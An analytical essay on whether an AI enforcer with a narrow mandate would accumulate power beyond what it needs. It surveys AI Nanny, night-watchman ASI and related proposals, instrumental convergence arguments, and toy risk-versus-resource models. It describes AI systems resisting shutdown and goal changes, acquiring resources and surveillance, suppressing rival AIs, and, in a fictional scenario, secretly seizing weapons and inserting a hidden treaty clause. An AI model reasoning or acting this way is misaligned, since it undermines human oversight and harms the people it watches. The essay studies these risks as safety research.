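# Would an AI Enforcer with a Narrow Mandate Expand Its Own Power?

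## What is a narrow-mandate AI enforcer, and what powers do proposals give it?

A narrow-mandate AI enforcer is a proposed AI system whose only job is to stop anyone from breaking a short list of prohibitions. The list typically includes engineered pandemics, wars of conquest and the building of unauthorized superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. No such system exists, but writers on the future of AI have proposed versions of it since at least 2011, mostly as a way through a period in which a small group or a single state might gain the means to do damage on a global scale. The prohibitions and any rules on how the enforcer may act make up its mandate, which is narrow because it leaves nearly everything else to human governments.

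Several of these writers compare an AI enforcer to a night-watchman state, a concept from political theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does little more. An AI enforcer would do something similar for the whole planet, or for many planets. It might not stay that limited, though, because an agent with modest aims may still find extensive power and resources useful. This concern draws on economics and the theory of AI.

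### Goals, means and expected utility

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to achieve something. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro defined an intelligent system similarly in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, and said his argument applied whether the system was built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it achieve its final goals. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of plane tickets, which people buy because they want to fly, not because they like tickets. Saying that an AI agent "wants" something means that its choices reliably tend towards that thing, and implies nothing about feelings.

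Economists describe such agents with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of a plan π is the average of those numbers over the outcomes o that might follow, each weighted by its probability:

E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

An expected-utility maximizer picks the plan with the highest total utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose a chess robot scores one point for each game it wins. A plan with a 60% chance of ten wins and a 40% chance of none has an expected utility of 6, so the robot prefers it to five certain wins. The calculation ignores how the robot wins and whom it harms, unless the designers include those factors.

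Omohundro argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would come to act like expected-utility maximizers, however they were originally designed. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and others can exploit its circular preferences. A system that can inspect its own workings has reason to remove such flaws before anyone finds them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) was more cautious, arguing in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet clever bookmakers or declines to bet. The expected-utility maximizer is therefore an idealization, and conclusions about it apply to a real system only as far as the system resembles it.

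### The instrumental convergence thesis

Omohundro concluded that the chess robot has reason, by its own scoring, to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more games. It also has reason to break into other machines and copy itself, because more computers would help it win. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) calls tendencies like these "drives" and defines them as ones "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Its list includes self-improvement, protecting the utility function from changes, self-protection, and gathering resources and using them efficiently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) argues again that a system that maximizes expected utility will develop subgoals of getting physical and computational resources, because most goals require them and having more usually allows better outcomes.

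Bostrom gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence. His thesis holds that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

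An agent with a modest final goal may still have a reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The argument depends heavily on Bostrom's condition that the agent can get the extra resources without giving up anything that matters to it. Elsewhere in the paper, he allowed that agents that cannot expand easily, or that have rivals of similar power, may often find that more resources are not worth what they would have to give up.

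The Arbital entry adds two cautions. The thesis describes a default, and designers can build exceptions to it, but only deliberately. And a strategy is not convergent merely because it would help. A $20,000 ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but they have no reason to buy it if they can get one for $400. Likewise, an enforcer that would benefit from more power might not seek it, because another strategy might serve its mandate better. The entry also describes a case somewhat like enforcing a treaty, in which a superintelligence's only goal is to keep one button pressed for as long as possible. Arbital argues that it would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain and repair them.

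### Footprint, required and surplus

An enforcer's footprint is the resources, surveillance and control over others that it holds at a given time. This includes chips, money, robots, cameras and the power to stop a laboratory from running an experiment. The required footprint is the smallest one that lets the enforcer carry out its mandate to an agreed standard, and anything beyond that is surplus.

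Under that definition, what counts as surplus depends on the agreed standard. Suppose an enforcer's only task is to prevent engineered pandemics. If the authorities accept one that stops nine plots in ten, it may only need to watch the firms that sell synthetic DNA, but if they insist that no plot ever succeeds, it may have to watch far more. So an enforcer can be large without having a surplus. One that monitors every big factory on Earth might need everything it has, while a much smaller one with a spare data center has a surplus.

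### Proposals from 2011 to 2026

AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011; journal version 2012) is the earliest proposal described here. He wanted to hold back the most radical technological change until people had worked out how to make it go well. His "AI Nanny" would exceed humans in general intelligence roughly as much as humans exceed apes. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and off, and would control a massive force of robots, with links to robot factories, building systems and self-driving cars. Its built-in goals include preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. They also include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which makes this mandate much wider than a short list of prohibitions.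 The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, and doing anything a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand.

One of his premises is that as technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. If he is right, the footprint any enforcer needs will grow over time, because more people will gain the means to break the prohibitions.

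Goertzel also answered the objection that Omohundro's argument applies to the Nanny. He said Omohundro's reasoning is mainly evolutionary and concerns an AI competing with rough equals, which the Nanny would not have so long as it did its job. This answers only part of the objection. Omohundro does appeal to competition to explain why agents become rational, but his argument about resources doesn't depend on it. Bostrom considered the same idea, that a superintelligence without rivals would stop at some modest level of resources, and called it "entirely unwarranted", since such an agent could still put more matter and energy into backup systems, defenses and computation. Goertzel's list of inhibitions is a stronger answer, because Omohundro's definition of a drive allows designers to counteract it, and the inhibitions are an attempt to do so.

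In *Narrow AI Nanny*, a manuscript from around 2018, Alexey Turchin argued that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the problems of controlling a superintelligence. He therefore proposed one that needs only narrow AI, which outperforms humans in particular fields such as data analysis or code-breaking and cannot improve itself. In his plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no other actor or coalition could successfully resist. The superpower takes over the world and sets up an "AI Police" with instruments in every research center capable of dangerous AI work. The AI Police would identify suspect researchers and companies from early signs, and would also cover biological risks and nuclear weapons. Advanced AI research would stop or proceed slowly along some safe path. Turchin compared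 the AI Police's work to what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots.

Turchin did not recommend any of this. He called the plan the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, but warned that carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral because it amounts to starting a war against the whole world. The plan also assumes that narrow AI is advancing while general AI lags, which was more plausible in 2018 than it is in 2026. Still, it shows that a less intelligent enforcer would not necessarily have less reach, since Turchin's relies on data, sensors and state power to make up for its limited ability.

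Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose job is to keep world peace. A leading power or a coalition would build it, on the assumption that engineers had basically learned to make AI systems trustworthy. Neyman suggested thinking of it as the centerpiece of a treaty between the United States and China, and noted that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022. If the ASI saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. States would still handle one-off murders and other small crimes.

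Neyman listed the night watchman's powers. It observes the world in enough detail to keep the peace, though with "minimally intrusive surveillance". It either prevents training runs that might produce a competing ASI or audits the results, possibly with extensive oversight of the training itself. It improves itself so that it can safely permit more capable AI systems. To gain resources for this work, it might take part ethically in the world economy, though Neyman was "pretty agnostic" about this. It stops attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the parties agreed in advance. The founding powers might also have to supply forces and resources at the start.

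Later items on his list widen the mandate. The night watchman would also block premature claims to outer space, keep anyone from locking in a permanent regime, and prevent extortion in negotiations between countries. Preventing extortion would require it to judge what counts as a fair threat in diplomacy, a very different task from destroying an invader's tanks. A commenter on the post compared the plan to a United States that polices the world while promising not to abuse its position, and thought the important difference might be that the enforcer would not use its surveillance for other purposes.

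The most expansive version is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organization Forethought. It takes up a passing suggestion in the space-governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, that every probe sent to settle another star system should carry a nightwatchman ASI. If an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, its neighbors may not hear of it for millions of years, so punishment after the fact is useless and enforcement has to be local and preventive. The nightwatchman would enforce three rules. Settlers must respect property rights, must not destroy the universe (some physicists' speculations leave open that a technologically mature civilization could), and must not create suffering on an astronomical scale.

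To enforce its mandate, the nightwatchman would hold a decisive strategic advantage in its colony. It would monitor industrial build-up and make sure that any new ASI is either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it. It, or a delegate it trusts, would be able to audit how the colonists use their computers. No probe could leave the system without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. The AI might also enforce contracts between distant parties at their request, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. Each new colony gets its own copy, so the nightwatchman's total footprint grows by design.

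Within a single mandate, the amount of surveillance an enforcer needs depends on the prohibition. In a footnote to *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought sets a target of well below one expected failure across all civilizations and the whole future. It is less strict about taxes, writing that if lax surveillance lets a few people dodge them, "that is not the end of the universe". For the gravest prohibitions, Forethought expects fairly extensive surveillance, plausibly of every large industrial facility in a star system. In another footnote, it compares this with Bostrom's "freedom tags", an idea for protecting a vulnerable world by surveilling individuals, and hopes that watching large-scale industry will be enough.

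### Consensus-1, a fictional enforcer

The most concrete description of an enforcer's hardware comes from fiction. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a scenario about three rival advanced AI systems, set mainly in 2027 and 2028. Elara-3 serves the United States, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 have their own goals and have secretly gained control over conventional and biological weapons. The three systems settle instead of fighting. Governments sign an AI arms-control treaty, and the three systems design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it.

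To do that, Consensus-1 must run on the majority of the world's AI chips. This requires new "treaty-compliant" chips that can run nothing else, and the AIs estimate that making enough of them will take nearly a year. The author does not explain why a majority is necessary. Presumably it is because a chip that can run only the enforcer cannot train a rival. In the meantime, the signatories use cruder methods. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors so that nobody can train a model on them, and post inspectors on site. Intelligence agencies hunt for undeclared computing power, which they hope to keep below 5% of the total. The surveillance needed to find hidden data centers and biology labs is "stifling, but bearable". By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development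 replaces the ban.

The figures are an author's guesses in a story, not evidence of what a real treaty would need. The story still helps separate the danger of an enforcer seizing power from the danger of a harmful mandate. Consensus-1 never seizes anything. It has an enormous share of the world's chips, but in the story it needs all of them, and for decades afterwards it acts as an impartial arbiter. The harm comes from a secret clause in its mandate, negotiated by Agent-4 and Deep-2, that gives half of outer space to Deep-2 and a quarter each to Agent-4 and Elara-3. Consensus-1 upholds this clause as faithfully as the public treaty, so humanity loses three quarters of its possible future even though the enforcer has no more power than its job requires.

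### The powers side by side

| Enforcer | Surveillance | Blocking of rival AIs | Self-improvement | Economic activity | Protection against removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny (2011) | Worldwide, online and physical | Prevents technologies that threaten its goals | Inhibited; no rapid gains in intelligence | Controls robots; helps to end scarcity | Will not change its own goals; rules for up to 200 years |
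| AI Police (around 2018) | Worldwide, without blind spots | Ban on advanced AI research, or slow progress on a safe path | None | Not specified; a superpower funds it | Not specified; rests on the superpower's advantage |
| Night-watchman ASI (2025) | Enough to keep the peace, minimally intrusive | Prevents or audits competing ASIs | A duty, with no stated ceiling | May take part in the world economy | Stops shutdown or changes outside agreed procedures |
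| Nightwatchman on probes (2026) | Industry, computing and launches in each colony | New ASIs must be aligned with it or unable to interfere | Not specified | Perhaps collects taxes; may enforce contracts | Decisive strategic advantage in each colony |
| Consensus-1 (fiction, 2026) | Inspectors and intelligence agencies, at least until it is running | Enforces a speed limit on AI development | Not specified | Runs on most of the world's AI chips | Not specified; its special chips run nothing else |

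The proposals grant these powers openly, as part of the job, so a night-watchman ASI that audited a rival's training run would be doing its duty. The powers overlap closely with what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts an agent will seek, especially in Neyman's proposal. Bostrom expected an agent to pursue survival, unchanged goals, better thinking and more resources as means to other ends. Neyman's proposal gives the enforcer a duty to resist shutdown and tampering, a duty to improve itself, and permission to earn resources. Such an enforcer would start out with much of what the thesis predicts it would seek, so the open question is what more it would acquire.

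An addition to an enforcer's power is easiest to recognize where the proposal sets a limit. Goertzel capped his Nanny's intelligence and term of office, so an observer could in principle notice if it exceeded either limit, but he did not cap the number of robots. Neyman set no ceiling on self-improvement or earnings, so his text doesn't specify when a permitted gain becomes excessive. Forethought comes nearest to addressing the problem, saying it would probably oppose the whole idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. Even with that guarantee, a nightwatchman could keep strictly to the code and still gather far more industry, computing power and information than the code requires.

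## Why would preventing a few things call for ever more power?

An enforcer could keep to its code and still gather more power than the code requires, because a prohibition becomes a different kind of goal once an AI has to enforce it. "Do not make a pandemic virus" is a conduct rule, which limits only what the agent itself may do, so anyone can follow it by doing nothing. "Make sure that nobody makes a pandemic virus" is an outcome goal, which requires that something not happen anywhere. Doing nothing does not achieve that, because somebody else may make the virus.

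An outcome goal like this is never finished. An enforcer that has prevented pandemics for fifty years still has to prevent one tomorrow. The goal also applies to everyone. Perhaps only a few hundred of the world's eight billion people would ever try to break the prohibition, but the enforcer cannot know in advance which ones, so it has some reason to watch anybody who could.

The enforcer's opponents also look for weak points and adapt. If it checks every order for synthetic DNA, plotters can buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. If it tracks the machines, they can steal one or build their own, and then the enforcer has reason to track the parts.

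Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, described a simple case of this from an OpenAI experiment. Two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them, although hiders had no direct use for a ramp. An agent with opponents has a reason to control things that would help them, as well as things it can use itself. The things that would help an enforcer's opponents might include laboratory equipment, computer chips and the skills of certain scientists. Carlsmith cautioned that it is unclear how much planning these simple agents did, and that OpenAI was not trying to discourage the behavior.

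Finally, the enforcer can almost always make success slightly more certain. Suppose its utility is 1 if nobody ever breaks the prohibition and 0 if somebody does. Its expected utility is then the probability that nobody does, so going from 99.9% to 99.99% is an improvement. According to Arbital, an agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is another that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. The superintelligence that wants to keep a button pressed meets this condition if using up one more star always raises its odds of success a little. An enforcer that wants a virus never to be released is in a similar position.

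### Five routes from prevention to power

An enforcer has to detect a violation before it can stop it. Bostrom noted that in standard models of decision-making, information never has negative value, and has zero value only if it could not change any of the agent's decisions. Evidence of a plot might appear in a shipping record, an electricity bill or a private message, so few kinds of data would be worthless to an enforcer. Bostrom added that these models leave out some complications, including that other agents may be able to see what the agent knows. People who learn that an enforcer reads their messages may hide things better, or stop cooperating with it.

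An enforcer also has to be able to stop what it detects. AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, on the page about instrumental convergence, they argue that a superintelligence would prefer surer plans and plans in which other agents make few or no important decisions. It would also prefer quick plans, because less can go wrong in a week than in a century. Suppose an enforcer finds a suspicious laboratory in a country where the police need a week to get a warrant. It could carry out its mandate better if it already had robots there or could cut off the laboratory's electricity.

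An enforcer can't prevent anything once it is destroyed, and a clever plotter might attack it first. The enforcer therefore has reason to want backup copies, spare data centers and its own power supply. It also has reason to resist when its overseers try to switch it off, unless its designers find a way to make it accept that. Bostrom pointed out that software can copy itself, so an AI agent need not care about any particular machine as long as something with the same goal carries on.

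For that reason he thought keeping the goal unchanged was in a sense more fundamental than survival. Anyone able to edit the mandate could delete "engineered pandemics" from the list and then build a virus without opposition. An enforcer therefore has reason to guard its code and to be wary of the people who can change it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study agents whose desires are picked at random, and found that rationality biases them towards preserving their desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because once an agent has dropped a goal, it is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. The dispute matters less for enforcers designed to protect their goals, such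 as Neyman's night watchman, which has a duty to stop unauthorized changes to its aims.

The last route is preventing rivals. Many mandates include this explicitly by banning unauthorized superintelligence, but even an enforcer concerned only with pandemics would have a reason to do it, because a stronger AI with other aims could disable it or design a virus it could not detect. Yudkowsky and Soares call preventing competitors an urgent goal with a deadline the AI does not control, and say it might push a young AI to act early. They add that a group of superintelligences would have the same reason to keep out newcomers, so dividing the job among several enforcers would not remove that reason.

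These routes give an enforcer reasons to seek power, but other reasons can outweigh them. Arbital compares this to a chess program, which usually seems to protect its pawns because they help it win, but will sacrifice one if that makes checkmate more likely. Similarly, an enforcer might hand back a network of cameras if that persuaded a hostile state to open its laboratories.

### A model of resources and risk

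A small model shows how the gains shrink as an enforcer grows. Let r be the enforcer's resources in some fixed unit, and let h be the chance of a violation in any one year. Assume that

h = h0 / (1 + r)

where h0 is the yearly chance with no enforcer at all, which the example sets at 1%. With 9 units of resources the yearly chance falls to a tenth of that, and with 99 units to a hundredth. If each year's risk is independent of the others, the chance of getting through T years without a violation is close to

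P = exp(−T × h)

For a century with no enforcer, this comes to exp(−1), or about 37%.

| Resources (r) | Chance of a violation per year | No violation in 100 years | No violation in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99 | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 999 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% |

Over a century, the first 9 units add about 54 percentage points of safety, the next 90 add about 8.5, and the next 900 add less than one. But the gain never reaches zero, because P always rises with r. An enforcer that cares only about P, and gives up nothing to get resources, never has a reason to stop acquiring them. If the authorities had agreed that 99% per century was good enough, the enforcer would need 99 units and any more would be surplus. An enforcer that maximizes P would still continue past 99, because its goal doesn't include the agreement.

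An enforcer of any fixed size eventually fails because its small yearly risk adds up. As the table shows, even 999 units give only a 0.005% chance of a million years without a violation. If "never" has no time limit, the footprint has to keep growing. Growth in proportion to time is too slow, because the total risk still rises without limit, but growth with the square of time is enough. If 1 + r equals (1 + t/10)², where t is the number of years since the enforcer started, it has about a 90% chance of preventing violations forever. It would have 120 units after a century and 10,200 after a millennium.

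The enforcer behaves differently once resources have a price. Let each unit cost c, paid once, and let each violation cause a loss V. The expected total cost over T years is

V × T × h0 / (1 + r) + c × r

The first part is the expected loss from violations, which falls as the enforcer grows, and the second is the price of its resources, which rises. The total is lowest when

1 + r = √(V × T × h0 / c)

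Suppose c is 1, V is 10,000 and the period is a century. The best size is then 99 units, which leaves an expected loss of 100 and has a resource cost of 99. If V is a million, the best size is 999 units. Stakes a hundred times higher therefore justify a size about ten times as large, and so does a period a hundred times longer.

The effect of the horizon depends on whether the enforcer's costs recur. If each unit costs c every year, as guards and electricity do, T appears in both the benefit and the cost and cancels out, so a longer mandate does not justify a larger enforcer. T matters when the enforcer buys something once and benefits from it for a very long time. Bostrom's self-copying space probe is an example, since an agent would have to build and launch it only once to start colonizing much of the universe.

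The model is only illustrative. Nobody has measured how the risk of an engineered pandemic falls as an enforcer grows, and the 1% is made up. Real risk might fall in jumps, for example when the enforcer gains access to one crucial country, and the years are not independent, since a plotter who fails in one year can learn from it. The model does show that anyone arguing that the enforcer would stay modest has to identify some drawback to expansion that would make it stop, and the prohibition itself does not supply one.

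### A bounded goal can still take unbounded effort

Giving the AI a goal with a limit in it may not solve the problem, as Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips to make suggests. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he made the same point about an AI told to make exactly one million. It can never be completely sure it has succeeded, because its memory might be false or its sensors faulty, so one more check may always look slightly better than stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, uses Bostrom's name for the result, "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense.

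The limit on paperclips bounds the utility the AI can get, but not the effort it will put into making sure it gets it. An enforcer's score is also bounded, since it can do no better than a 100% probability of prevention, but it can still put any amount of effort into getting closer to 100%.

The argument applies more strongly to an enforcer than to the paperclip maker. The paperclip maker's doubt is about paperclips that already exist, and after a few thousand counts the remaining chance of error is tiny. An enforcer is unsure what people will do and what they may be hiding now. The risk of a violation is real, and it could grow as technology improves, as Goertzel expected. Extra cameras would also reduce that risk by more than a ten-thousandth recount would reduce the paperclip maker's chance of error.

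Limiting an enforcer's territory does not remove the problem either. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe, to build stronger defenses and bigger computers for planning how to use the planet. An enforcer whose mandate covers only Earth could reason the same way. Bostrom also concluded that discounting, which means giving less weight to the distant future, would not eventually make expansion pointless, because it shrinks the distant drawbacks of expansion by the same factor as the distant benefits.

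Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general claim in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of their online supplement. They argue that an AI would want all the resources it could get if it has even one goal that is never fully satisfied or that it is never certain of having achieved, or one thing that it wants to defend until the end of time. In their simplest example, a superintelligence that only wants a particular car to be red could still spend energy making sure that the car is red and building defenses so that nobody could paint it blue. An enforcer is never certain that no plot exists, and it has a prohibition to defend for as long as the mandate lasts.

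### Whether a dominant enforcer already has enough

Many people find these conclusions far-fetched, because capable agents often just do the task they are given. Someone told to win a chess game could buy a supercomputer or drug the opponent, but a strong player just plays. An agent with ample resources for its task and a clear path to success has little reason to look for other means. The night-watchman proposals rely on a similar idea, since they would give the enforcer a decisive strategic advantage from the start. If no state or coalition can resist it, the enforcer may not need more power.

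How far this reply applies depends on the task. A chess program chooses only among legal moves. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, is far harder than winning at chess, but an AI can also work on it without acting on the outside world. Founding a ten-trillion-dollar company is difficult and depends on thousands of other people, so it requires gathering money and influence. Enforcing a prohibition is more like founding the company than finding the proof, because it involves the whole world and opponents who fight back.

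Nobody knows where on this scale a task becomes dangerous, but a mandate that covers only a few giant facilities may well be safe. If a prohibited weapon could be made only in three enormous factories, an enforcer that controlled all three would have little to gain from more power. An enforcer that had to find a virus made in a garage could not reach that point so easily.

An agent that cares only about its probability of success never quite has enough resources to stop acquiring more. An enforcer with 999 units that doubled its resources would raise its chance of success over a century from 99.9% to 99.95%, and it would take that gain if it had to give up nothing for it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky similarly disputes the view that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system offers them so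 much more. Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, which he compares to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault. Arnault would not miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks. An enforcer that watches nearly everything might likewise have no reason to leave the last few rooms unwatched.

The comparison works only if the rich agent has no reason to give. Arnault might well pay $77 for a dinner, and designers could give an enforcer a reason to leave those rooms alone. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes this approach for AI systems that have picked up goals their developers did not intend. It compares such goals to hunger, which evolution made very strong in humans but which is now relatively cheap to satisfy. A goal like that becomes dangerous when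 the best way to fulfil it is to get around the developers' control, and developers could avoid this by satisfying the goal themselves.

For an enforcer, this would mean giving it the cameras, chips and legal powers its job requires, so that it doesn't need to take them secretly. The approach suits goals that take few resources to satisfy, and "no violation, ever" is not obviously one of them. Redwood's essay also does not present satiation as a lasting solution for AI systems far more capable than humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They think even an AI that could be fully satisfied might see people as a threat, because people could build a rival superintelligence.

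### The price of expanding

Gaining more power usually takes effort, so a sensible agent might not bother. Carlsmith considered this objection as it applies to humans. Most people do not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. He concluded that people's apparent modesty fits the instrumental convergence thesis, since they do seek power when it is easy to get.

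People also live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws that punish theft, and most of them accept moral limits for reasons beyond avoiding punishment. A dominant enforcer would have no equals and might be the only effective police force. The same dominance that was supposed to mean it had enough would also remove much of what normally discourages taking from others.

Technology further reduces the effort that expansion takes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that agents who seem lazy may only lack easy opportunities. They ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a friendly genie could do it reliably and warn them of every side effect. A smarter agent with more resources can do more with the same effort, so a dislike of effort restrains it less and less. In the model, if a unit takes a hundredth of the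 effort, the best footprint grows about tenfold.

Expansion can also backfire. New surveillance may provoke sabotage, drive cooperative scientists away or create a system that somebody could steal and misuse. If each unit of resources adds a little risk k of its own, the yearly chance of a violation becomes

h = h0 / (1 + r) + k × r

An enforcer that gives up nothing to get resources now has a reason to stop acquiring them. The risk is lowest when 1 + r = √(h0 / k). With h0 still at 1% and k at one in a million, the best size is 99 units, and the chance of a century without a violation is about 98%. With 999 units, that chance falls to about 90%, because the extra 900 units add more risk than they remove.

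This is probably the best reason to expect restraint from an enforcer that cares only about its mandate. But it is uncertain because the enforcer can also reduce k. It might do this openly, by explaining its actions and accepting inspections. It might also disarm the people who object. If that cut k by a factor of a hundred, the enforcer's best size would rise about tenfold. Which method is easier depends on how strong the enforcer is. By definition, nobody could successfully resist an enforcer with a decisive strategic advantage, so open resistance would restrain that enforcer least.

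Some of the risk would remain, because it does not come from enemies. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence without rivals might choose not to develop a technology, for instance because it doubted its own stability. A world government might avoid tools that would help rebels, or easily made weapons that would cause havoc if the government collapsed. A global surveillance network could help rebels if they stole it. An enforcer worried about this might keep the network small, or build it in separate pieces that would be little use to a thief.

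### Other values and narrower goals

Designers could also give the enforcer a goal that includes privacy, self-government and human welfare as well as preventing violations. The cost c would then include the harm its resources do to people, and the enforcer would stop expanding when that harm outweighed the extra safety. Replying to Rory Svarc in *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne were sympathetic to the similar point that an AI might want power only moderately, just as a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it gives some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

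Yudkowsky and Soares reply that adding a modest goal to an unlimited one still leaves an unlimited total. They point out that people want a fixed amount of oxygen but also want to make the world better, which has no limit. This is right when the goals don't conflict, as in their example. But a strong preference for leaving people's homes unwatched conflicts with surveillance and can limit it. That preference would not stop the enforcer from using resources that nobody minds losing, such as uninhabited planets.

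How well the limit holds depends on the stakes. If the designers value privacy a hundred times more, the best footprint in the model falls to about a tenth. But some proposals include prohibitions where V is close to unlimited, such as Forethought's ban on destroying the universe. If V is a trillion times larger, the best footprint is a million times larger, and no ordinary concern for privacy would offset that. The designers would have to put a maximum on V or forbid certain methods whatever the expected benefit, which would make those limits conduct rules. They would also have to accept a somewhat higher risk of the worst violations, which the people who wanted the enforcer may be unwilling to do.

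Carlsmith suggested changing the kind of objective an AI has, and was most interested in short-term ones. An agent that cares only about the next day has little time to gather and use power, and little reason to make sacrifices for a later advantage. It may also give up power once it has finished using it. He also mentioned objectives that "benefit less from marginal resources", meaning that a little more money or computing power makes little difference to them. An enforcer could have an objective of both kinds if its job were to inspect a fixed list of laboratories today and report what it found. The number of laboratories would limit how many inspectors it could use, and the job would be over by evening.

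Carlsmith saw two main problems with short-term objectives. First, people want AI systems to do long-term work, and competition would push developers to automate more of it. Second, current training methods select systems for good performance without directly controlling their objectives, so developers may not get the short-term objective they intended. Long training tasks with many steps seem likely to produce long-term objectives by default. He added that a very capable system could do great harm in a short time. The enforcer has a further problem because prevention is itself a long-term job. An inspector who cares only about today has no reason to look for a plot that will take two years, and an enforcer that plans for such a plot has the long-term goal its designers were trying to avoid.

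Carlsmith also questioned the argument's assumption that a capable AI will notice when power would help it and then seek it. He described an AI that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favors one town over another, but never considers plans that involve seizing power. Training might produce systems like this, since developers would punish any power-seeking they could see. He thought such training would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand the world well enough to plan while consistently overlooking one useful kind of plan. Training an enforcer this way would be harder still, since designers would have to teach it to consider surveillance and force when they serve the mandate, but to overlook any beyond what the mandate needs.

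Even so, Carlsmith listed this part of the argument among those where its abstractions were most likely to mislead. Tarsney (2025) formalized similar ideas in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He concluded that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth" but might be of limited use for prediction, partly because one cannot always say which of an agent's options gives it more power.

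## Do the formal results on power-seeking apply to an enforcer?

Tarsney joined other researchers trying to formalize the instrumental convergence thesis. The best-known theorems describe what agents with most possible goals would do, which is useful when nobody knows an agent's goal. But an enforcer's designers choose its goal and write it down. The theorems can give them a starting expectation, but to find out whether their enforcer would seek more power than it needs, they have to examine its mandate.

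### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe made of separate regions. Each region is in some state, such as "empty desert" or "desert with solar panels". At every step, the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions. Its options in a region depend on the resources it sends there, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. A utility function scores the final state of each region, and the agent picks the plan with the highest total score.

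Their argument concerns regions the agent is indifferent to, meaning that its score is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for actions in such a region that produce new resources and eventually replace whatever they used up. For example, solar panels take energy to build but later generate more than that. If the agent has enough idle resources to start, adding a cheap lunch to its plan never lowers its score, and the new resources raise its score if the best plan it could hope for requires them. So it will gather them unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

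This result doesn't assume a randomly drawn goal, so designers can check a specific mandate against it. Take an enforcer that loses a point for every region that ends up containing an engineered virus. If no virus could ever be in the asteroid belt, the enforcer is indifferent to what happens there, so it loses nothing by building an asteroid factory that replaces the resources it uses. It does care whether a city contains a virus, but it scores all virus-free versions of the city equally, including one with a camera in every kitchen. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that a powerful agent won't leave humans alone unless it values the state of the places where they live, and that even then those places are not necessarily safe. This enforcer values only the absence of viruses in those places, so its mandate doesn't protect the people there from surveillance.

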